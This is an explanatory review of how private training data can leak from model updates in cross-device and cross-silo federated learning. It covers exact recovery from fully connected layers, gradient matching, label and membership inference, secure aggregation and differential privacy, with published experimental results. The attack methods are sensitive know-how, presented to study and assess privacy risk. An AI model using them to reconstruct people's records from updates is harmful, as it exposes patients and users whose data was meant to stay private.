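# Cross-device and cross-silo federated learning: exposure to privacy attacks on gradients

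## The two settings and what the server receives

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering that data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines the changes from all parties into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data and much of it is private. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since adopted the method to learn jointly from records they are not allowed to pool. Most papers call the parties "clients", though "participant" describes a phone and a hospital equally well.

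Each participant sends the server a message called an update. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. But the information it does contain may be private. They gave the example of a simple text model whose only input is a list of the words that occur. The gradient is zero for every word the person did not type, so the non-zero entries of the update reveal exactly the words the person did type. Researchers have since attacked much less transparent models using gradient inversion, which works back from an update to the training examples. How much an attacker can recover depends heavily on how the training is organised, which differs between phones and institutions.

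### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, described a phone-scale round in five steps:

1. The server picks participants from those that qualify. A phone might check in only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen phones download the current model and a training program.
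3. Each phone runs the program on its own data and so computes an update.
4. The server collects and combines the updates, sometimes dropping the slowest phones once enough have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

A round's cohort is the set of participants whose updates are combined in that round. In *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) list only four steps for institutions: download, train, upload and aggregate. They leave out participant selection because they expect every institution to take part throughout.

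The server needs only the combined updates to improve the model. In the plain form of the protocol, though, it receives each update separately, and what an update contains depends on which of two standard protocols the participants run.

### FedSGD and FedAvg

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters $w$, a long list of numbers. For a given training example, the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's output is, and the gradient $\nabla\ell$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the model by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step against the gradient.

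Under FedSGD, participant $k$ computes a single gradient, averaged over all $N_k$ of its examples $(x_i, y_i)$ at the current model $w_t$, and sends it:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} \nabla \ell(w_t; x_i, y_i)$$

The server averages the gradients, giving more weight to participants with more data, and takes one step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{N_k}{N_{\mathcal{C}}}\, g_k$$

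Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the cohort, $N_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the total number of examples its members hold, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

FedSGD needs a great many rounds, and for phones a round is expensive. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, while computation on the phone costs almost nothing by comparison. Their answer was FedAvg, in which each participant does more work between messages. It splits its $N$ examples into batches of size $B$, takes one SGD step per batch, and passes over its whole dataset $E$ times (each pass is an epoch). The number of local steps is therefore

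$$U = \frac{EN}{B}$$

In one of McMahan and colleagues' trial runs, a participant with 600 images, batches of 50 and 20 epochs took 240 steps. The server then averages the participants' models with the same weights as before. If the batch is the whole dataset and there is one epoch, the participant takes a single step ($U = 1$) and FedAvg becomes FedSGD. With more local work, McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

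The server sent out the starting model, so it can subtract the returned model from it. Writing $w^{(0)} = w_t$ for the starting point and $b_\tau$ for the batch used at local step $\tau$, the difference is

$$\Delta = w^{(0)} - w^{(U)} = \eta \sum_{\tau=0}^{U-1} \nabla \ell\big(w^{(\tau)}; b_\tau\big)$$

If a participant takes one local step, dividing $\Delta$ by $\eta$ recovers the gradient exactly, so it makes no difference to an attacker whether the participant sends its gradient or its new model. The difference is large when the participant takes several steps. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the server then has the two endpoints $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(U)}$, while the intermediate models stay on the participant's machine. Dividing $\Delta$ by $\eta U$ gives only the average gradient along the path between the endpoints.

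An attacker who wants to retrace that path needs the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs. Whether a server has them is disputed. In *SoK*, a systematic review of published attacks, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote that any server can easily get the gradient, the model, the dimensions of the data and the number of examples $N$. They classed knowledge of the local training settings as a strong assumption, because participants need not disclose them. That seems to understate the risk for phones, because in the round that Avent and colleagues describe, the server sends out the training program, so its operator will normally have chosen those settings. The phone still does not share the order in which it shuffled its examples into batches. Among institutions, whether the server has the settings depends on who writes the training code.

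### Phones and institutions

Avent and colleagues named the two common patterns. Cross-device federated learning runs across very many phones or similar devices. Cross-silo federated learning runs among a few organisations, each with its own store, or silo, of data. They set the typical features of the two side by side:

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Organisations or data centres, typically 2 to 100 | Phones or other devices, up to 10¹⁰ |
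| Availability | Almost always available | Only a fraction at any one time, often varying with the time of day |
| Addressing | Each has an identity, and the server can contact it specifically | No identifiers, so the server cannot pick out a given device |
| Participation | May take part in every round and carry information from one to the next | Likely to take part once per training task, with nothing carried over |
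| Reliability | Few failures | 5% or more of a round's devices drop out |
| Main bottleneck | Computation or communication | Often communication |
| Division of the data | By example or by feature | By example |

"Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning" gives rough sizes for phone-scale training. The population is one million to ten billion devices, of which 100,000 to 10 million contribute to a single model. Each round uses 50 to 5,000 devices, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

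If a cross-device run lasts 2,000 rounds and the server picks 1,000 phones at random for each round from a population of 100 million, it makes two million selections. The average phone therefore takes part 0.02 times, and a phone that takes part at all almost always does so only once. In a cross-silo run of the same length, ten hospitals that train in every round send 2,000 updates each.

The claim that a device usually takes part once depends on a very large population. If the same two million places were filled from a million phones, the average phone would take part twice. Availability is also far from random, because phones tend to qualify at night, when they are idle and charging, and some qualify much more often than others. McMahan and colleagues, writing before large systems were common, expected each phone to join a small number of rounds per day. The lack of identifiers is a design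 choice, made for privacy and because there are so many devices, and it lasts only as long as the operator keeps to it.

The cross-silo column is also approximate. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of two to hundreds of institutions, and notes that in some cross-silo projects, too, only some members take part in a given round. It estimates that typically less than 1% of phones are available at any moment. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) still makes the same distinction as the 2019 survey, between 2 to 100 mostly reliable organisations and a large number of devices that join and leave.

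A real system can combine elements of both settings. Wang and colleagues call them two of many possible forms and mention networks of vehicles as another. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) describes three silos, each of which represents a group of phones and trains for ten epochs on that group's location histories. The server receives updates from three clients, as it would from a consortium of three organisations, though the data came from phones. Organisations can also split data by feature, as when a bank and a shop hold different facts about the same customers. They then exchange intermediate results instead of model updates, so attacks on updates do not carry over directly.

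The two settings are also unequally documented. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of institution-scale projects. They found that adoption was still limited, and noted that the most prominent production systems run on phones. Figures for phone-scale training therefore come largely from the companies that operate it, whereas "2 to 100 institutions" describes a looser collection of pilots and consortia.

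### Who might be looking

The server has the best view of the updates because it receives every one in every round, unless something hides them. Avent and colleagues define a server attacker as anyone with full access to the machine, whether by design or by breaking in, which includes a rogue employee and an intruder as well as the company itself.

A fellow participant receives the shared model in each round it joins, and can subtract one round's model from the next to work out the cohort's combined update. A phone rarely receives two consecutive models, but a hospital in a consortium receives nearly all of them. An outsider sees only the finished model. In phone-scale systems that model may go out to hundreds of millions of devices, and anyone who fully controls one of them can read the model's parameters. A consortium often gives the finished model only to its members, so Avent and colleagues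 expect fellow participants to be a more important threat there than outsiders. The engineers who run the training fall between participants and outsiders, since they may see a whole series of intermediate models.

The most important distinction for the server is whether it is honest-but-curious or malicious. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives, while a malicious server alters the protocol or the model to extract data. The two differ in what the attacker can change, although the labels suggest a difference in motive. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes the honest-but-curious attacker as one who can store and process all incoming data but cannot write and deploy new code on the server. Without that limit, a malicious server can send out a model whose parameters or architecture it has changed so that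 the training examples can be recovered from the update.

Most published attacks assume an honest-but-curious server, according to Du and colleagues. They consider attacks by a malicious server impractical because participants could easily detect them, and Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) agree in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. This argument depends on somebody checking the incoming model. A hospital's engineers could do that, but a phone trains while idle and charging, and its owner will not check the model, so any check would have to be part of the phone's software.

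### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of a cohort's updates without seeing any single one. In the best-known version, each participant adds random masks to its update, and the masks cancel in the sum. Other versions divide the work between several servers that are assumed not to collude, or run it inside sealed hardware. The protocol fits FedAvg well because a weighted average needs only two sums, $\sum N_k \Delta_k$ and $\sum N_k$. According to Daly and colleagues, an honest-but-curious server can observe only the aggregate. They treat a malicious server as an open problem, since it could inject specially crafted messages into the aggregation to isolate one person. Secure aggregation also does not limit what the sum itself reveals, which depends on what went into it.

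Differential privacy limits how much any one contributor's data can change what a computation produces. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit, and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in O) + \delta$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, adding or removing one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. The usual method in federated learning is to clip each update, shrinking it if its overall length exceeds a fixed bound, and then add enough random noise to obscure any one clipped update's contribution.

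The protection that noise provides depends on who adds it. If the server adds it after combining the updates (central differential privacy), it protects people against anyone who later sees the model, but not against the server, which has already received the updates without noise. If each participant adds noise before sending its update (local differential privacy), this also protects against the server, but the model learns much less because each update needs enough noise to hide it alone. Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each participant adds less noise than it would need to protect its own update, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum, where the combined noise is enough to provide useful protection.

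The definition also leaves open what "one unit" is, so the same $\varepsilon$ can mean very different protection in two systems. The unit can be a single record, everything from one person, or a whole institution's dataset. On phones the natural choice is the person, since one device usually means one user and its update summarises that user's data. Among institutions the choice is harder. Wang and colleagues note that many cross-silo projects will be interested in the conventional guarantee, which covers one record. If a patient has forty scans, that guarantee covers each scan separately, and in the simplest case, where $\delta = 0$, the bound for the patient as a whole weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $40\varepsilon$. Protecting the whole patient is possible but awkward if several hospitals have treated the same person. Protecting the institution hides whether a given hospital took part, which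 in a consortium of five means hiding one of five contributors.

### Four quantities

What an attacker can recover, and how the two settings compare, depend on the number of examples behind a single update, the batch size and number of epochs the participant uses to train on them, and the size of the cohort whose updates the server sums. Cohort size matters most when secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

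The third factor is label collisions. In a classification task, every example has a label, the answer that the model should learn to give, and a collision occurs when two or more examples behind the same update or sum share a label. How common collisions are depends largely on the task. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word has thousands of possible labels, but a model that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" has only two, so any three scans must include a collision.

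The last quantity is the number of rounds in which an attacker can observe the same participant. It depends on the length of the training run, the size of the population and any rule that makes a device wait before it takes part again.

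## How training data is recovered from one update

The four quantities all affect how examples mix inside a gradient. This mixing is easiest to see in a fully connected layer. If the layer's gradient comes from only one example, an attacker can recover the layer's input with a single division.

### Exact recovery from a fully connected layer

Each neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies every entry of its input $x$ by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

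$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

The neuron's error is $c = \partial \ell / \partial z$, the rate at which the loss changes as $z$ rises. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = c$$

A FedSGD update contains both the weight gradient and the bias gradient, so the server can recover the input $x$ by dividing the first by the second. If the input is (3, 5) and the error is 0.2, the participant sends a weight gradient of (0.6, 1.0) and a bias gradient of 0.2, and the division gives (3, 5). The server does not need to know the label or anything about the rest of the network.

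The division fails for any neuron whose error is zero. This is common because many networks pass $z$ through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron with a negative $z$ has no effect on the loss. But a layer often has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the attacker needs only one with a non-zero error.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that an attacker can always compute the input to a fully connected layer, wherever the layer is in the network. If every layer is fully connected, this leads back to the original input. Image classifiers, though, usually start with convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the whole picture. Each weight's gradient therefore adds up contributions from every position, even for a single image. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient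 Matching* (2022) attributes the exact solution for fully connected layers to the absence of this weight sharing. In a typical image classifier, then, the division at the final layer yields only the features that earlier layers extracted from the image.

With more than one example, a fully connected layer mixes its inputs too. Suppose the batch also contains the input (1, 1), with an error of 0.6 at the same neuron. The gradients add up, and the division gives

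$$\frac{0.2\,(3, 5) + 0.6\,(1, 1)}{0.2 + 0.6} = \frac{(1.2,\ 1.6)}{0.8} = (1.5,\ 2)$$

which is neither input. (Averaging over the batch halves the top and the bottom and so changes nothing.) *ARES* (2026) derives the general rule, which is that the division returns an average of the inputs weighted by their errors, here a quarter of (3, 5) and three quarters of (1, 1). The weights can be negative. If the second error were −0.6, the result would be (0, −1), which does not even lie between the two inputs. Nor can the attacker tell from this neuron alone that anything is wrong, because a single input of (1.5, 2) with an error of 0.8 would produce exactly the same gradients.

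Other neurons can help undo the mixing. Because of the ReLU, each neuron is active for only some examples. If a second neuron is active only for (1, 1), dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient returns (1, 1) exactly. The attacker has the model, so once it knows the label it can calculate what (1, 1) contributed to the first neuron: (0.6, 0.6) to the weight gradient and 0.6 to the bias gradient. Subtracting this leaves (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and the division now gives (3, 5).

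*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that repeats this subtraction until no examples are left or no neuron isolates one. It infers each label from the bias gradients. A server that only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94 to 100% of batches of up to 128 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, in one FedSGD round. The attack works only if the network's first layer is fully connected and followed by a ReLU. Such networks are unusual for photographs but common for tables of medical or financial records.

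### Gradient matching

Where no exact solution is available, an attacker can search for an input that would have produced the observed gradient. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. The attacker makes up a random input and a random label.
2. It feeds them to the shared model and computes the resulting gradient.
3. It measures the distance between this gradient and the one the participant sent.
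4. It adjusts the input and the label slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats from step 2.

Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model. Here the attacker holds the model $w$ fixed and adjusts the data to match the observed gradient $g$:

$$\arg\min_{x,\,y}\ \big\|\nabla \ell(w; x, y) - g\big\|^2$$

Zhu and colleagues recovered small images almost pixel for pixel. They also recovered sentences from the gradients of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Within thirty iterations, the search turned random word fragments into a nearly complete conference notice about volunteer applications and child care. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The models were untrained, and Zhu and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in their image network with a smoother function because the search needs second derivatives.

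Geiping and colleagues made the attack work on more realistic networks. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already handles an example, while its direction carries information about the content. They therefore compared directions only, using cosine similarity, and added a penalty:

$$\arg\min_{x \in [0,1]^n}\ 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla \ell(w; x, y),\, g\rangle}{\|\nabla \ell(w; x, y)\|\,\|g\|} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

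The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. With this objective they reconstructed recognisable ImageNet photographs, one at a time, from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network. The amount that leaked depended heavily on the picture. For example, photographs of tench, a kind of fish, came out clearly, but almost nothing leaked from one of a black swan.

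### What the attacker knows beforehand

Total variation is an example of a prior, meaning knowledge about the data that the attacker has before seeing the gradient. Very different inputs can have similar gradients, and a prior makes the search favour those that look like real data. Natural images tend to be smooth, so the attacker can use the smoothness penalty without gathering any extra information.

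Batch normalization layers provide a stronger prior. They rescale a network's internal values using their mean and variance over the current batch, and keep running averages of both statistics. In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) penalized guesses whose internal statistics differed from reference values. They also ran several searches from different random starting points and pulled the results toward a common average, because each run tended to put the object in a slightly different place. They recovered individual ImageNet photographs from batches of 8 to 48.

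Du and colleagues consider access to a participant's batch statistics a strong assumption, because participants usually need not upload them. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that if participants do upload their running averages, the server can calculate the batch's statistics from them. By default, the new running average is 90% the old one and 10% the current batch's value. If the server sent out a mean of 2.0 and gets back 2.1 after one training step, the batch mean was (2.1 − 0.9 × 2.0) / 0.1 = 3.0.

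The attacker can also use a generative model $G$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, argued that a gradient alone is often not enough to reconstruct the data, and searched for the right $z$ instead of the right pixels:

$$\arg\min_{z}\ \mathcal{D}\big(\nabla \ell(w; G(z), y),\ g\big)$$

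where $\mathcal{D}$ is any measure of distance. There are far fewer numbers to find, and every candidate looks plausible. The drawback is that a sharp result no longer proves that the details came from the participant, since the generator may have supplied them. Guo and colleagues found that methods of this kind recover the general content of an image but not the original itself, so an attacker might end up with a convincing face that belongs to nobody in the training data.

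### Reading labels from the last layer

Most classifiers end in a fully connected layer with one neuron per class, whose outputs the network converts into probabilities $p_k$. With the usual loss function, cross-entropy, the error at the neuron for class $k$ is

$$c_k = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is the true label} \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The errors are then 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and only the true label has a negative error. The bias gradients equal these errors. If the layer has no biases but its inputs come from a ReLU, the nonzero weight gradients have the same signs as the errors, because each is an error times an input that is never negative.

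*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) used this rule to identify the label of a single example correctly every time on three image datasets. The joint search for input and label that Zhu and colleagues had proposed identified between 79% and 90% of labels correctly. Starting with the correct label leaves only the image to find and avoids the risk of a wrong label misdirecting the whole search. On one face image, iDLG needed 90 iterations to reach a result that took the joint search 200.

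Attacks on images therefore usually recover the labels first. Guo and colleagues make label recovery the first step of their general algorithm for gradient matching, but many experiments assume that the attacker already knows the labels. Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, call that assumption unrealistic. It makes successful attacks look easier than they are, but it strengthens negative results, because an attack that fails with known labels is unlikely to succeed without them.

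For a batch, the errors average out, but the number of examples in each class can still be recoverable. If $N_k$ of the $B$ examples have label $k$, the bias gradient for that class is

$$h_k = \bar{p}_k - \frac{N_k}{B}$$

where $\bar{p}_k$ is the average probability the model gives to class $k$ across the batch. An untrained model with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1. If the batch has 20 examples and $h_k$ is −0.2, then $N_k$ must be about 20 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 6. A trained model's probabilities vary more, so Chen and Vikalo estimated them with a small auxiliary dataset and then solved for all the counts together. If the participant trains for several epochs, they simulate how the probabilities shift along the way.

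This method recovers how many examples have each label, but not which example has which label. The counts alone may be sensitive, because in a hospital's update they could be the number of patients with each diagnosis. An earlier method by Yin and colleagues also recovered a batch's labels, but it assumed that no label occurred twice.

### How researchers classify the attacks

Recent reviews sort reconstruction attacks by method. Guo and colleagues use three classes, which differ in what the attacker needs and what it gets back:

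| | What the attacker does | What it needs besides the update | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization-based | Adjusts a guessed input until the gradients match | Nothing | The original input, often at low quality |
| Generation-based | Uses a generative model to produce the input | A trained generator, an auxiliary dataset or a particular type of network | A sharp but merely similar image, or a rougher version of the original |
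| Analytics-based | Calculates the input directly | A malicious server | The original input, often at high quality |

Du and colleagues have two classes because they treat searching a generator's inputs as a form of optimization. *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 107 publications and arrives at three classes much like those of Guo and colleagues. It also distinguishes eight kinds of attacker by what each can see and change.

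The analytics-based row now needs a correction. According to Du and colleagues, an honest-but-curious server could use direct calculation to recover only a single image, and only from a shallow model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered whole batches without altering anything, so the use of direct calculation no longer implies that the server is malicious, at least for networks that start with a fully connected layer.

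Gradient matching has changed less. Valadi and colleagues note that its core objective is essentially the one Zhu and colleagues used in 2019, with better priors. They tested it on modern image classifiers and object detectors and concluded that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct an image from a modern, performance-optimized model, even if the update comes from a single image. They gave their attacker the labels, which strengthens the finding, but did not give it a generative model of the participant's data. They also tested only vision models, so the result provides little evidence about text or patient records.

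### Membership and property inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a participant trained on it, so it does not need to reconstruct anything. If the training data comes from a cancer clinic, confirming that a patient's record was used reveals a diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues describe an early version, in which the attacker trains a classifier on gradients to recognise batches that contain the record. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can examine the model's parameters from those who see only its outputs. A federated server can examine the parameters.

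Property inference tries to learn general properties of a participant's data. Geiping and colleagues give the example of inferring from a face-recognition update whether the person wears a hat. In *Fed-Listing* (2026), an honest-but-curious server tries to infer the mix of labels a participant holds. It simulates federated training on its own auxiliary data, records the last-layer gradients, and trains a model to predict the mix from them. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) adds source inference, in which the attacker tries to find out which participant a record came from. This attack is more natural in a consortium, where the participants are named institutions.

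A membership attack only has to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, whereas reconstructing even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels means finding 3,072 numbers. A gradient may therefore be too mixed for reconstruction but still reveal membership, so a failed reconstruction does not show that an update is safe to share. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone does not stop membership inference, which is why designers typically combine it with differential privacy.

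### Measuring a reconstruction

Most experiments on images report how closely the reconstruction resembles the original. The commonest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, and converts it to decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives a PSNR of 20 dB and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 dB, so a higher PSNR is better. Because PSNR compares pixels position by position, a reconstruction that shows the right object slightly out of place scores much lower. Geiping and colleagues' reconstructions averaged 19.8 dB on an untrained network and 14.0 dB on a trained one, yet the images from the trained network looked better.

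Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) matches human judgement more closely than pixel-based measures do. It runs both images through a network trained on visual tasks and adds up the weighted differences between the network's internal representations of them at several layers. Lower scores mean a closer match, and identical images score zero. In *Dealing Doubt*, Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) recommend feature-based measures like this because pixel-based ones can miss significant leaks.

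Neither score measures privacy directly. Yin and colleagues proposed a closer measure, the share of reconstructions whose nearest match in a collection of images is the true original. Carletti and colleagues warn that similarity scores often underestimate the risk when the reconstruction is only approximate, since a blurred face may still be recognisable. Similarity scores can also overestimate the risk. Du and colleagues found that attacks failed to recover the fine details that held the most private information, so a reconstructed letter could score well even though nobody could read it.

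## How batch size and local training limit recovery

Averaging a gradient over a batch mixes a participant's examples together, and taking several local steps before sending an update mixes them further. Both make gradient inversion harder, even when the server sees each participant's update separately. An honest-but-curious server can only work with the mixed update it receives, but a malicious one can alter the model so that a single example stands out. The amount of mixing needed depends heavily on the data. Mixing a few dozen small images can be enough to defeat an attack, while text often remains readable after the same amount of mixing.

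### Counting the unknowns

Suppose the attacker already knows the labels and needs only the inputs. A batch of $B$ examples with $D$ numbers each has $B \times D$ unknowns, while a FedSGD update contains $p$ numbers, one for each parameter of the model. Du and colleagues proved that if

$$p < B \times D$$

then at least one other batch produces the same gradient as the real one. Even an attacker who matches the gradient perfectly cannot tell which of the two the participant used.

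Their proof adds a small change $\delta$ to a batch $x$. This changes the gradient $\Phi(x)$ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $\Phi$, with $p$ rows and $B \times D$ columns. The gradient stays about the same if $J\delta = 0$, which is a system of $p$ equations in $B \times D$ unknowns. Such a system always has a nonzero solution when there are more unknowns than equations.

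ResNet-18, the 18-layer image classifier that Du and colleagues used for these experiments, has about 11.7 million parameters, and its gradient has one entry for each. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so a batch of 78 has more unknowns than the gradient has entries. With colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the batch would have to exceed about 3,800 images.

The argument shows that unique recovery is impossible above the limit, but recovery is not guaranteed below it. Du and colleagues expect the practical threshold to be much lower, because models are sparse and attackers have limited computing power. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) explains that the problem stays difficult even when the gradient has more entries than the image, because the relation between them is highly non-linear. Exceeding the limit does not make the data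 safe either, because the second batch might differ from the real one only by faint noise, and if it differs more, a good prior may rule it out.

### Larger batches and larger images

To find where attacks fail in practice, Du and colleagues gave the attacker the exact gradient from one FedSGD step on an untrained ResNet-18. They compared plain gradient matching with three stronger versions, which added a smoothness penalty, batch-normalization statistics or a generative model. They counted an average LPIPS above 0.1 as a failure. The attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and on batches of fewer than 30, and the generative attack worked best on larger data. Resolution was tested only on single images and batch size only on 32-by-32 images, so the attacks could well fail on a batch of 29 images at 64 by 64 pixels.

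They also counted individual images, treating one as recovered if its PSNR was above 18 dB and its LPIPS below 0.1. These are their results for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes:

| Images in the batch | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching: share of images recovered | 67% | 35% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient matching: chance of recovering the most exposed image | 95% | 99% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
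| Generative attack: share of images recovered | 48% | 26% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Generative attack: chance of recovering the most exposed image | 83% | 88% | 55% | 8% | 9% |

Du and colleagues took these figures as support for using the average score, because the images in a batch are usually recovered about equally well. That seems too generous, since increasing the batch size protects the typical image sooner than the most exposed one. With batches of 20 images, gradient matching recovered only 4% of the images but still had a 48% chance of recovering the most exposed one. With the generative attack, that chance was about 9% even at 100 images.

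### More local steps

Under FedAvg, the attacker has only the sum of the gradients from all the local steps, not an exact gradient. A simple attack treats this sum as a gradient at the starting model, so every term after the first adds error. Du and colleagues derived this error for a fully connected network and found that it builds up as the participant takes more steps.

They then measured the effect on batches of four images from CIFAR-10 and eight from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Each participant used its whole batch at every step, and lower LPIPS means a closer match:

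| Local steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10, generative attack | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.161 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-100, gradient matching | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-100, generative attack | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.151 | 0.185 |

Du and colleagues wrote that attackers can still reconstruct the data after two steps of local training. Their figures support this in three cases out of four. The exception is gradient matching on CIFAR-10, which was already past the 0.1 line. By four steps, every attack had failed. At one and two steps, the larger batches were reconstructed better, possibly because their images came from 100 classes and were less likely to share a label.

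In a more realistic test, participants split their images into small batches and trained on each batch once. The attacks failed once there were between three and six batches, or 12 to 48 images in total. Knowing the batch size made almost no difference to the attacker. After ten batches of CIFAR-10 images, gradient matching scored 0.143 with this knowledge and 0.145 without it. The dispute over whether a server knows the local training settings therefore matters little for these attacks.

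Better attacks have since been able to work after more local steps. An attacker can search for a stand-in, a single model whose gradient resembles the average over all the local steps, instead of assuming that the gradient came from the starting model. An earlier method searched for this stand-in on the straight line between the starting model and the returned one. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lets the stand-in move off that line, because real training rarely follows a straight path. It also averages the gradients of two models on either side of the stand-in, and adjusts the models and the guessed images together.

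They tested the method on participants with 50 CIFAR-100 images in batches of ten. The reconstructions had an average PSNR of 26.1 dB after 100 local steps and 23.9 dB after 250. Matching the gradient at the starting model, as Geiping and colleagues did, gave 14.9 and 12.0 dB. The new method's averages are well above the 18 dB that Du and colleagues required. Its LPIPS scores, 0.12 and 0.21, are above their failure threshold of 0.1, but LPIPS depends on the network that compares the images and on how the images are scaled, so the two studies' scores may not be comparable.

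The 250 steps were 50 passes over the same 50 images. When Xia and colleagues kept the images fixed and added steps, reconstruction quality rose until about 25 steps, then declined. When they increased the number of images from 10 to 200, quality fell. Repeated passes over a small dataset therefore hide much less than the same number of steps over new data.

Xia and colleagues' main experiments still favoured the attacker, because they used small, untrained networks and gave the attacker the correct labels, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The use of untrained networks probably matters most. Du and colleagues trained nine image classifiers for 100 rounds and attacked them during training, and the attacks worked mainly in the early rounds. For VGG-11, the reconstructions stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds.

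### Modern image models

Valadi and colleagues tested five modern image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, giving the attacker the gradient of a single image after a single step. They repeated the attack with many settings so that they would not mistake a badly tuned attack for a resistant model.

Valadi and colleagues recovered recognisable structure only from Swin-T, a transformer that processes an image in small windows, and only as coarse shapes and colours. Their attacks recovered faint traces of colour from ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T, and little but noise from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16. When they added a second image to the batch, the reconstruction from Swin-T also became noise. None of the three object detectors they tested, which locate things within a picture, leaked an image under normal training.

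The exceptions depended on details of the design:

- **Order of operations.** A ResNet-18 that normalizes its values before each convolution leaked small images from batches of 16. One of the same size that normalizes afterwards did not.
- **Inference mode.** A finished model makes predictions with batch normalization's stored averages. If participants also train with them, the resistant ResNet-18 leaks, and so does one of the detectors, YOLOv8-nano.
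- **Image size.** Swin-T and SwinV2-T leaked accurate reconstructions when Valadi and colleagues adapted their first layers to images of 32 by 32 pixels.

They attribute the effect of inference mode to normalization, which during normal training depends on the image the attacker is trying to recover. Each change to the guess therefore also changes how the network rescales it, which makes the search much harder. In inference mode, normalization uses stored averages, so it is only a fixed scaling and shift.

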